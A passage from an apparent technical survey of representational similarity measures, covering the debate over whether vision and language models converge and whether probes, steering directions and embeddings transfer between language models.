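Agreement on one set of inputs also doesn't guarantee agreement on another. The fine-tuned BERT models performed almost identically on ordinary sentences and very differently on misleading ones. A measure that rated them as different would have lost points on a benchmark built from the ordinary sentences and gained points on one built from the misleading sentences. Comparing the models' full output probabilities instead of their accuracy helps, but Nielsen and colleagues proved that even nearly identical probabilities can come from quite different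 last layers.

Probes and stitching can also mislead. A probe detects information in a layer whether or not the network uses it. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* therefore disables groups of units and checks whether a measure's response matches the change in the network's performance. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that a stitched network could reach high accuracy even when the connecting map fed a late layer of one small image classifier into a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the map produces activations that differ from those the second network normally receives but happen to lead to the right answer.

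Measures also do better on a benchmark when their invariances suit its definition of success. When Bo and colleagues tested which measure best separates trained from untrained networks, Procrustes did very well. When they tested which best separates architectures, soft matching did best. Soft matching pairs up individual neurons, so its score changes under rotation. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) grades measures by how well they separate families of models, and again ranks soft matching first, followed by Procrustes and linear regression, which is the order from the strictest mapping to the most flexible. Flexible measures are meant to overlook many of the differences between families, so ranking lower on this test does not make them worse measures.

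### Choosing a measure for a question

The tests support different measures for different questions.

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Do two models behave alike on certain inputs? | their outputs on those inputs | they may differ on other inputs |
| Do they arrange inputs alike overall? | Procrustes similarity and CKA together | neither isolates fine local structure |
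| Do they agree on which inputs are closest? | neighbour overlap, or RSA weighted towards close pairs | small distances are easily disturbed by noise |
| Would a refitted linear probe work equally well on both? | linear regression in both directions, or GULP with the probe's penalty | needs many more inputs than dimensions |
| Did a change remove low-variance information? | Procrustes distance or PWCCA | PWCCA also reacts strongly to the random seed |
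| Do single neurons play the same roles? | soft matching | unsuitable where the coordinates are arbitrary |

In the first row, similarity scores predicted behaviour on unusual inputs weakly at best, so testing behaviour directly is better for anyone who mainly cares about it. Internal comparisons are more useful when the question is about a model's internals, such as whether a probe will transfer, or when nobody knows which inputs would reveal a difference.

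Published rankings of measures may not hold for a new model, but repeating Ding and colleagues' sensitivity test takes little compute. The test involves deleting components from a layer until a probe for the property of interest starts to fail, then checking whether the measure's value has changed by that point. If there is a second training run with another seed, the distance between the two runs shows how large a change has to be to count. Where retraining takes too much compute, as it does for most large language models, an earlier checkpoint or a lightly fine-tuned copy can serve as a rougher reference.

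## Whether vision and language models converge

Many of the problems described so far arise in the dispute over whether models trained on images and models trained on text come to represent the world alike. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that neural networks with different training data, objectives and even modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and captions are shadows of the events behind them. In 2026, four other teams re-examined the evidence, mostly with the same models, and each reached a different conclusion.

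### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues expect convergence for three reasons. Few representations suit many tasks at once, so fewer are open to a general model than to a specialised one. If there is a single best representation, a large model is more likely than a small one to find it. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the range of representations further.

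To work out what models might be converging to, they describe a simplified world. It consists of separate events, each with exactly one image and exactly one caption. A vision model learns to tell pairs of images that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the inner product it gives to images *a* and *b* is

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that the two images occur close together. The logarithm is positive if this happens more often than chance. Since images and captions match one to one, the captions of two events occur together exactly as often as their images do. A language model trained the same way on captions alone therefore arrives at the same inner products, apart from the constant.

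Centring removes the constant, so the two models have identical centred Gram matrices. CKA is then 1, Procrustes distance is 0, and each input has the same nearest neighbours in both models. This is far more agreement than anyone has measured between real vision and language models.

The argument relies on a one-to-one match between images and captions. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real data lack this match. For example, no image expresses "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that when two modalities carry different information, the shared information limits how similar their representations can become.

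The argument also depends on the training objective. Shi and colleagues study a finite version of this world and prove that a learner with another common objective, the spectral contrastive loss, learns the ratio itself instead of its logarithm. The two learners' distances have the same order but different sizes, so CKA between them stays below 1 however much data they have. In simulations, 94 of 96 pairs of learners gave the same order for all distances among eight test inputs, but this took about 17 billion examples. Image networks trained with the two objectives on 500,000 images differed even in which inputs were neighbours. Convergence across objectives may therefore be limited to the order of distances even in theory, and may be much weaker in practice.

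### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more of 19 benchmark tasks had more similar representations. This suggests convergence, but 60 of the 78 were residual networks trained on a wide variety of real and synthetic image sets, so differences in training data may explain part of the pattern.

Their better-known experiment compared vision models with language models:

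1. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions, and gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models.
2. For each layer of a language model, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the caption. For each layer of a vision model, they used the class token, an extra position that summarises the image.
3. They clipped activations above the 95th percentile, because transformers have outlier dimensions, and scaled each activation vector to length 1.
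4. They computed neighbour overlap with k = 10 for every pair of layers and reported the highest value.

The overlap rose roughly in line with how well the language model predicted text. Language models that agreed more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without captions, also did better on commonsense questions and mathematics problems. The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of an item's ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

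The result depended on how captions were represented and how similarity was measured. There was no strong agreement when the caption's last token was used instead of the average over tokens. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. The paper defended neighbour overlap on the grounds that it may not matter exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable if the claim concerns neighbours, but the paper's theoretical argument predicts agreement about all pairs, so neighbour overlap tests a much weaker claim.

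### The trend in CKA after calibration

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 204 pairs of models, drawn from 12 language models and 17 vision models. They calibrated each score against shuffled inputs, and the calibration covered the search for the best pair of layers. They then measured how strongly the scores followed the language models' capability.

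| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

They concluded that models converge only in their local neighbourhoods, and called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The results for video were similar. Calibrated CKA between video and language models showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose with the language model's capability if the video model was large enough.

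Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them. Their evidence is that RBF CKA with a small bandwidth shows no agreement after calibration, but this result is hard to interpret because RBF CKA carries little information at very small bandwidths. A more direct test of distances is described below.

They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one. Two models that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, so the original hypothesis implies theirs, but not the reverse. They describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence, not proof of its absence.

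### How calibrating the best layer can reverse a trend

Shi and colleagues dispute even the claim that evidence is lacking. The chance baseline of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, so when one calibrates the maximum over all pairs of layers, the pair with the highest baseline sets the threshold, even if a different pair has the highest real score.

In a hypothetical example, a small language model's best layer has a CKA of 0.40 with a vision model and a chance threshold of 0.05, while another of its layers has a threshold of 0.10. A larger model's best layer has a CKA of 0.45 and a threshold of 0.06, but another of its layers has a threshold of 0.30. Calibrating the best layer alone gives 0.37 for the small model and 0.41 for the large one. Calibrating the maximum uses the higher thresholds and gives 0.33 and 0.21. The larger model now scores lower because of the threshold of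 a layer that wasn't its best match.

Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The trend in the next table is the rank correlation between CKA and language-model size, averaged over 17 vision models.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Trend, raw maximum | Trend, calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
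| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |

In Pythia, raw CKA rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameter count, while the threshold rose by only 0.006, so the upward trend remained after calibration. In the other families, the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. The team could predict the thresholds from each model's own activations, without comparing any models, which is good evidence for the mechanism. When they compared fixed layers (the middle or the last) instead of searching for the best pair, calibration did not change the sign of the CKA trend in any family.

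This does not restore the original CKA trend as evidence, because the raw score alone cannot show convergence if chance similarity rises as fast. But losing the trend after calibration doesn't show that convergence is absent. The order of the steps is not the whole explanation, because calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, contrary to the team's prediction. Comparing fixed layers or using debiased CKA, whose chance baseline is zero for every layer, avoids the problem. Calibration changed the trends of debiased CKA and neighbour overlap by at most 0.06.

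The figures for individual families are also weak evidence. This test included only three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three sizes can occur in six orders, so a perfect trend would arise by chance one time in six. Size, depth and width also increase together within these families, so it is hard to tell which of them matters.

### Clipping and the direction of the trend

Neighbour overlap between vision and language models remains after calibration, but it is sensitive to preprocessing. Shi and colleagues compared the middle layers of BLOOMZ models and vision models, and subtracted the average score for shuffled inputs. Agreement rose with model size under the original preprocessing, which clips large activations and then scales each vector to length 1, but fell when they left out the clipping.

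| Preprocessing | Trend in CKA | Trend in neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and length normalisation | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Length normalisation only | −1.00 | −0.92 |

A trend of −1.00 means that CKA fell each time model size increased, for essentially every vision model. A likely reason is that without clipping, a few outlier dimensions largely determine which items count as neighbours. If the influence of these dimensions grows with model size, larger models will seem to agree less with vision models.

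Clipping is a sensible precaution, though it has the drawbacks described earlier. The reversal comes from one model family at one depth, so it may not be typical, but it affects the one trend that all the teams had accepted. Claims that larger language models share more neighbours with vision models should include the qualifier "after clipping", at least until someone tests more families without it.

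### Neighbours among millions of items

A set of 1,024 items is small for judging neighbours. If it contains only two cars, they will probably be each other's nearest neighbours in both models, even if the models would arrange a large collection of cars quite differently. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original items as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, using DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

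| Items searched | Overlap, k = 1 | Overlap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In a large collection, the vision model's closest match may be a car photographed in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car. Both matches are reasonable, but they no longer agree. Pairs of models from the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in collections of 1 million and 15 million items. One of these pairs was two sizes of OpenLLaMA, which one would expect to be alike. The comparison of DINOv2 with CLIP's vision model is more informative because they were trained with different objectives.

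An overlap of 0.008, or about 1%, is still more than 10,000 times what would be expected by chance. Koepke and colleagues argue that an overlap this small but this far above chance suggests partial, coarse agreement, because two identical representations would agree on neighbours at every level of detail.

When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered the nearest 1% of items, the overlap stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the "local" neighbourhoods of Gröger and colleagues are quite broad. In a collection of 15 million, the nearest 1% is 150,000 items. With a million items, better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 at k = 10, but they did when k was 1% of the items. Overlap between text and video and between text and audio, measured on up to 100,000 items, also fell at fixed k and stayed stable at 1%.

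Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to the change of scale. An item counts as a shared neighbour only if both models place it among the k items nearest the query. As more items are added while k stays at 10, the nearest 10 lie closer to the query, and smaller disagreements between the models are enough to put an item in one model's nearest 10 but not the other's. Overlap can therefore fall even if neither model changes.

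With k = 10, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the set grew from 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs. Each doubling of the set cut the overlap by about a third for these pairs, by 14% for pairs of vision models, and by less than 1% for pairs of small language models that differed only in their random seed. Overlap due to chance would halve with each doubling. When k was the same share of the set, overlap for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by no more than 4%.

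The two teams disagree less than their wording suggests. Both find that overlap is stable at a fixed share of the items and that it falls faster between modalities than within one. The fall alone is weak evidence against convergence, because it also occurs between some pairs of vision models. The difference in rates is stronger evidence, and it supports Koepke and colleagues' view that vision and language models agree more on broad groupings than on details.

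Another problem lies in the measure itself, because real images have many valid captions and captions fit many images. In an experiment that added up to 12 generated images for the same text, near-copies filled the vision model's list of neighbours, while the language model's list still had room for other texts. The overlap between the two lists fell even when k, the number of neighbours compared, was 1% of the items. Overlap stayed stable under a version of the measure that adapts k to how crowded each neighbourhood is and treats all images of one text as a single match. Low overlap on such data is therefore not evidence that the models disagree.

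### Newer language models

If the hypothesis is right, agreement with vision models should keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, from BLOOMZ to recent releases. They fitted a line relating a benchmark score to overlap with DINOv2 for the models in the original study, then used it to predict the overlap of newer, stronger models.

Agreement had levelled off on four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, where the line predicted the newer models' overlap less accurately than their average did (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). The result was the same when the test included only base models, which have had no further training as assistants. The old trend partly continued on HellaSwag and Wikitext, two benchmarks closer to predicting text, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49. Calibrated CKA and RSA scores did not follow the trend on these two benchmarks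 either.

This prediction failed, but possibly for a reason consistent with the original hypothesis. Wikipedia captions are short, and a better language model cannot extract information that a caption doesn't contain. Huh and colleagues had expected such a limit and found that more detailed captions raised the overlap. The test also kept the vision model fixed. Koepke and colleagues found the same levelling off with all four sizes of DINOv2, but they leave open what happens when vision and language models improve together.

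### Agreement relative to a same-modality ceiling

To test whether short captions were limiting agreement, Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Agreement between DINOv2 and 12 language models rose with the length of the description but levelled off at 100 to 250 words. As a ceiling for comparison, they used the agreement between two good vision models on the same photographs.

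Vision and language models reached 83 to 92% of this ceiling by CKA, but only 51 to 58% by RSA. The gap arises because CKA depends mostly on the directions with the largest variance, while RSA depends on the order of all distances. When the team kept only the three largest principal components of each model, which carried 80% of the weight in CKA, RSA between vision and language peaked at 0.75. It fell to 0.55 with all components. The smaller components were not just noise, because adding them kept bringing each model's distances closer to those of its full representation.

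Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two modalities share a coarse layout but organise the details differently. The test with principal components supports this, but another of their results fits it less well. When they compared only photographs of the same class, where any agreement must concern details, RSA reached 77 to 85% of the vision ceiling. For class averages, which contain only the coarse layout, RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. Relative to the ceiling, the modalities therefore agreed about as well on details within a class as on the arrangement of classes.

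They also argue that the remaining gap comes from how the models organise information rather than from missing information, because longer descriptions stop narrowing it. But 500 words still leave out much of a photograph, such as textures and exact positions, and Gemini may leave out the same kinds of detail however long its description is. The high agreement between language models doesn't settle the question, since they all read the same text. A better test, which the team proposes for future work, is whether a model can reconstruct an image from text without losing anything. If it can, missing information could no longer explain the gap.

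### Links and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing neighbour overlap with CKA mixes up two differences. Neighbour overlap is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical similarities. Separating the two differences required a global measure that ignores the sizes of distances.

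They used the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all items. To build it, one goes through all pairs of items from closest to furthest and adds a link whenever the two items are not yet connected through earlier links. In the toy layer from the first section, this links cat with dog and car with truck, each pair 2 units apart. A link of 6 units then completes the tree by joining the animals to the vehicles. A tree over n items always has n − 1 links, and the overlap between two models is the share of these links that appear in both trees.

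On the same 204 model pairs, with the same kind of calibration, tree overlap behaved almost exactly like neighbour overlap. Both were above chance for every pair and rose with model size, and their rank correlation across pairs was 0.968. You et al. conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then required the two models to agree on the length of a shared link as well. After dividing each model's distances by their 90th percentile, they gave every shared link a weight of

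exp(−|log(distance in X) − log(distance in Y)| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. The next table shows how much of the original calibrated overlap remained. It also shows the average rank correlation with language-model size, computed within each family.

| τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap remaining | Tree overlap remaining | Correlation with size, neighbours | Correlation with size, trees |
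|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No length requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |

The fall to about 6% mostly reflects how strict the requirement is. The percentages are roughly what one would expect if the two lengths of a shared link differed by 15 to 20% on average. Whether that difference is large depends on how much distances vary overall, and in wide layers they often vary little. The study compares only models of different modalities, so it does not show how closely two vision models would match.

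The drop in the correlation with size, from 0.91 to 0.38, is more informative. If larger models shared more links and the lengths of those links matched as well as in smaller models, the score should still rise clearly with size at τ = 0.1. The drop suggests that lengths match less well in larger models, which offsets much of the gain in shared neighbours. Results were similar with cosine similarity instead of distance, with distances adjusted for the local shape of the data, and with 143 pairs of video and language models.

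### How global is a spanning tree?

Tree overlap and neighbour overlap are similar because both depend on nearest neighbours. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, as long as no two distances are equal. These links make up at least half of the tree. In the toy layer, they are two of the three links, and the third connects animals and vehicles.

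Nearest-neighbour links make up a larger share of the trees in real models. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models compared on 2,047 captioned images, they made up 84 to 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap was typically only 1.2 to 1.3 times the nearest-neighbour overlap at k = 1, so it mostly repeats a local measure.

You et al. acknowledge that individual links may be short, but call the tree global because its links together connect the whole set. This is true of the tree, but the score counts every link equally. If two models have the same structure within clusters but arrange the clusters differently, only the few links between clusters will differ, and the score will hardly change.

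The evidence for global convergence must therefore come from the remaining links, which bridge groups of nearest neighbours. Two models shared more of these bridges than expected by chance in 93% of pairs at middle depth and in all pairs at the last layer, which is evidence of some common structure beyond nearest neighbours. It is unclear whether this common structure increases with model size. In BLOOMZ, the trend at the last layer was 0.57 but was not statistically significant (p = 0.23).

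### Criteria of different strength

Shi and colleagues argue that the other teams reached conflicting conclusions partly because they tested criteria of different strength. Exact agreement on all distances implies agreement on their order, which implies agreement on every item's neighbours and on the spanning tree. None of these implications works in reverse, and neither of the last two criteria implies the other. Huh and colleagues' theory concerns the strongest criterion, but their evidence concerns one of the weakest.

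This explains how the results can all be true, but it leaves open how real vision and language models differ. Their distances might have the same order and differ only in size, as happens in theory for the two learners with different objectives. Shi and colleagues tested this by looking for a rule that converts one model's squared distances into the other's. After a straight-line fit, allowing any rule that preserves the order explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy for a typical pair of models. The models therefore also differ in which items are closer together, so describing them as having the same structure with different distances would overstate their similarity.

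### Similarity and reality

Even perfect agreement between models would not show that they converge to a shared reality, which is the "Platonic" part of the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of different modalities align but calls this further claim unmotivated. It points out that the shared reality in the original argument is a probability distribution over events, which is not a representation that models could converge to. This seems to be mainly a problem of wording, because the argument's simplified world does specify an endpoint, the table of how often events occur together.

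*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on how activations vary together cannot settle what a representation is about. Suppose two models respond alike to horses and to cows seen in the dark. A high similarity score doesn't show whether both models represent horses and mistake the cows for them, or represent a wider category that includes both animals. The paper suggests studying how a model uses the representation in tasks.

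Vision and language models might also converge because of human choices rather than a shared reality. Much of the training data for both kinds of model comes from the internet, where people choose what to photograph and how to describe it. Koepke and colleagues would expect such overlapping data to produce broad agreement on categories. Huh and colleagues themselves note that researchers may steer AI systems towards human-like representations. Neighbour overlap cannot show whether models are converging on the world itself or on how people tend to depict it.

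### What each side can still claim

Huh and colleagues were right that separately trained vision and language models share many more neighbours than chance allows. With their preprocessing, the other teams also found that better or larger language models shared more neighbours with vision models, at least among models released by 2024. This supports convergence on broad groupings over that period but does not establish a common endpoint. The levelling off in newer models is evidence against one, unless short captions or fixed vision models caused it.

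Gröger et al. have shown that a rise in raw CKA between the best-matching pair of layers is not evidence of convergence. Their suggestion that convergence is only local is less secure, because their method can remove a real global trend and their neighbourhoods are not very local. The evidence best supports the finding of Koepke et al. that the models share coarse structure, although the reason for the remaining gap is still uncertain. The results of You et al. support the claim that agreement on links is more robust than agreement on distances, but not yet the claim that global structure converges.

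Shi and colleagues call global convergence an open question, and the evidence supports that. Their reversals come from a handful of sizes in each of a few old model families. These results show that a trend can depend on the protocol, but not which trend is typical. A more decisive study would use many sizes of recent vision and language model families. It would compare fixed layers by debiased CKA and by neighbour overlap, with neighbourhoods set to several fractions of the items, both with and without clipping. It would also report a same-modality ceiling for each score.

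## Shared concepts and transferable directions across language models

For AI safety, the most useful kind of convergence would be for a concept found in one language model to exist in another, so that researchers could reuse its probe or steering direction. This would not require whole layers to be similar. Similarity scores are indirect evidence of shared concepts. A more direct test is to transfer a probe or direction to another model and see whether it still works.

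### Natural abstractions and universal features

Two hypotheses predict that this should often succeed. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021. He observed that only a little of the detail in a system, such as a tree, affects anything far away, and proposed that a wide range of minds, human and artificial, will learn concepts that summarise the detail that does. If so, an AI system would have internal counterparts of many human concepts, which developers could use to specify what it should do.

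In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues put forward the universality claim in interpretability, that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Two networks could have a feature in common merely because they share an architecture or training text, so the claim leaves open whether people have the same features.

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) proposes a weaker version of the convergence claim, in which individual features may differ between models but are arranged similarly, up to a rotation. It infers from high similarity scores that steering vectors may be transferable. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger version, in which networks with the same objective and kind of data should converge so closely that one can learn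 to translate between their representations without running the same text through both. Its project page goes further and says that all text encoders "learn nearly the same representations".

Yamins and Nayebi give a theoretical argument for universality down to single neurons. They assume that, at each of two adjacent layers, a linear map plus an offset exactly relates the activations of two ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit puts a bend in the next layer's activations where its input crosses zero. The maps cannot remove these bends, so every unit the task uses must match a unit in the other network, up to scale. The share of matched units is at least the number the task requires in that layer, divided by the layer's width. The result is therefore strongest for networks with no spare units. It is harder to apply to large language models, which may have many, and it doesn't cover the residual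 stream, where single coordinates have no special role.

### What the transfer of a direction requires

Suppose a linear map M turns model A's activations into model B's, apart from an offset, and a second map N goes the other way. A steering direction δ is a change to A's activations, so it becomes Mδ in model B. A probe w takes an inner product with A's activations, so using it on B requires first converting B's activations into A's with N. This is the same as using the probe Nᵀw on B directly. The two rules give the same result if M is a rotation but not if it stretches some directions, as in the earlier example of a steering vector and its matching probe.

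Transfer by a fitted linear map therefore requires the two models' representations to match only up to an invertible linear transformation, and CCA is invariant to such transformations. This kind of transfer can work even when CKA is low. The layers [10u, v] and [u, 10v] from the four-input example have a CKA of 0.02, yet a linear map carries every direction from one layer to the other without loss.

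A high CKA does not guarantee transfer. An earlier section showed that the layers [10u, v] and [10u, w] have a CKA of 0.9999, although no linear readout can recover v from the second layer. A good overall fit does not guarantee transfer either, since the best map from the second layer to the first explains 99% of the variance but misses v completely. A concept such as deception may well have low variance on ordinary text, so its transfer needs to be tested separately.

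### Features found by sparse autoencoders

Comparing concepts across models is difficult partly because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate these features. It expresses each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, ideally corresponds to one concept.

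Lan and colleagues compared such dictionaries by first pairing each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activations correlated with it most strongly on the same tokens. They then applied SVCCA and RSA to the paired latents' directions, so each row of the matrix was a feature instead of an input. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when they paired latents at random, and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.0004.

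Both scores are far above chance, but they cover only the latents that remained after filtering. The team removed latent pairs that responded to punctuation or similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several latents matched the same one. Typically, about 20% of latent pairs remained. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, two closely related models, 7% remained and SVCCA was only 0.3. The models in each pair also shared a tokenizer, and most model pairs came from one developer's model family.

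A linear map between the two dictionaries that stretches some directions much more than others would be expected to produce this gap between SVCCA and RSA, but noise could also produce it. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, most dictionary directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the distances between them are almost equal and small errors can change how those distances rank.

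Results for groups of related concepts were more mixed. Between two Pythia models, 24 latents for emotions had an SVCCA similarity of 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Between two Gemma models, 21 latents for countries had a similarity of 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Another approach is to train one dictionary for several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for four models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model had its own encoder and decoder, but all four used the same latents. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries did. Training explicitly rewarded the use of the same latents across models, so some of the agreement comes from the method, as the team acknowledges. The best evidence that the agreement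 is not purely an artefact is that the activations of shared latents still correlated across models when latents were selected separately for each model. These correlations were much stronger than those between separately trained dictionaries matched afterwards.

### How superposition can hide agreement

Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) argue in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* that superposition distorts alignment scores, so two models can look less alike than their features are. The four-input example shows how this can happen if each input activates a different feature and both models have to fit the four features into two neurons. Each model places the features at the corners of a square, but feature 1 is opposite feature 4 in one model and opposite feature 3 in the other. The two models' layers are then [u, v] and [u, w], whose CKA and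 mean CCA are both 0.5.

The two models have identical features and differ only in how they pack them. An ideal sparse autoencoder would give each corner its own latent, so each input would activate exactly one latent, the same one in both models, and CKA between the two sets of latents would be 1.

The same packing can cause a fitted linear map to transfer a feature's direction incorrectly. The best linear map from [u, v] to [u, w] keeps u and sets the other coordinate to zero, because w is uncorrelated with both u and v. It maps the direction for feature 1, which is (1, 1) in both models, to (1, 0). In the second model, this direction lies halfway between features 1 and 2, so steering along it promotes both. The transfer fails even though the second model represents feature 1, so a failed transfer does not show that the target model lacks the concept.

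### High similarity despite different answers

A similarity score can also be high when models behave differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 91 pairs of models, drawn from 14 language models in eight families, on 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They grouped the problems by how many models solved them. They also split each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly.

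| Comparison | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Hard problems (at most 4 of 14 models correct) | 0.897 |
| Easy problems (at least 10 correct) | 0.830 |
| Hard mathematics problems | 0.76 |
| Easy mathematics problems | 0.89 |
| Layers before the dividing point | 0.875 |
| Layers after it | 0.274 |
| Problems on which the two models gave the same answer | 0.906 |
| Problems on which they gave different answers | 0.951 |
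| Trained models | 0.612 |
| Untrained models | 0.864 |

Usama and Chang found that for science and misconceptions, CKA was clearly higher when models failed than when they succeeded. They suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over a hard problem, which makes their activations more alike, but their evidence for this is correlational. The difference for commonsense was negligible (0.007). Mathematics was the only category where CKA was higher when models succeeded, which they attribute to there being few correct ways to do arithmetic. If similar representations reflected a shared understanding, one would expect that pattern in the other categories too.

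The size of these differences is uncertain because the scores are CKA without debiasing on about 200 problems per group, and a difference in effective dimension between groups could change them. The direction is probably right, since neighbour overlap, which has a low chance baseline here, was also higher for hard problems (0.645) than for easy ones (0.584).

Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models (0.592) than between trained ones (0.435), which chance cannot explain. Two untrained transformers probably respond similarly to prompts that share tokens or a format. Much of the raw similarity between language models may therefore come from the prompts and the architecture.

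The drop from 0.875 to 0.274 is the largest effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the same study's CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode inputs in the same way but reason differently. They infer this from activations and final answers, without comparing the reasoning steps.

They also tested transfer using probes that predict whether a model will answer correctly. A probe trained on one model was right 66% of the time on another, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. However, they describe no map between the models' coordinates, and without one a probe has little meaning in another model. In a separate test, removing the directions that best predicted correctness changed only 5.5% of answers to problems that most models solved, so the information in those directions seemed to have little effect on the answers.

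### Translating embeddings without paired texts

The strongest evidence for shared geometry comes from embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector for uses such as search. Jha and colleagues trained a network called vec2vec to translate between two such models' vectors. They gave it each model's vectors for a million passages, with no passage common to both sets. They trained it to make translated vectors indistinguishable from the target model's real ones, to recover a vector after translating it there and back, and to preserve the inner products between passages' vectors.

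To test the translator, they embedded new passages with both models and checked how often a translated vector's nearest neighbour was the target model's vector for the same passage.

| Test | Candidates | Correct match nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia passages, models with different backbones | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Wikipedia passages, models all built on BERT | 8,192 | 99–100% |
| The same BERT models with no translation | 8,192 | 99–100% |
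| Tweets, different backbones | 800 | 53–100% |
| Medical records, different backbones | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| Text-only models into CLIP | 8,192 | 0–35% |
| CLIP into text-only models | 8,192 | 0–72% |

The third row shows that the BERT-based models needed no translator. They probably inherited a common coordinate system from BERT, so their compatibility is not evidence that separate training runs converge. The first row does provide such evidence, and the result is striking because the network never saw a matching pair. However, training the network was unstable, and the team kept the best of several runs.

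Cosine similarity can be misleading here. When vectors were translated from the model GTR to the model E5, their average cosine similarity with the correct vector was 0.83 for Wikipedia passages and 0.82 for medical records. But the correct match was nearest 84% of the time for the Wikipedia passages and 1% of the time for the medical records.

A network as flexible as vec2vec might create a correspondence that the two spaces lack. *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) largely rules this out by replacing the network with a nearly orthogonal linear map. The method centres both sets of vectors and finds 20 clusters in each. It matches the clusters by comparing their similarities within each space, then uses them as reference points to form rough pairs of passages. A Procrustes fit on these pairs gives a first rotation, which further rounds of matching and fitting improve. Using about 52,000 passages and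 less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, the method placed the correct match nearest 96 to 100% of the time.

However, "nearly the same" is an overstatement, because Dar's translated vectors had an average cosine of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the correct ones. In 768 dimensions, that is easily enough to pick out one passage among 8,192, but a cosine of 0.7 means that only half of the squared length lies along the correct direction. Dar points out that centring lowers these cosines by removing the shared mean, which makes up 30 to 70% of the original vectors' length. The centred values are more informative, though, as earlier sections showed. A map fitted on paired passages might also translate more accurately.

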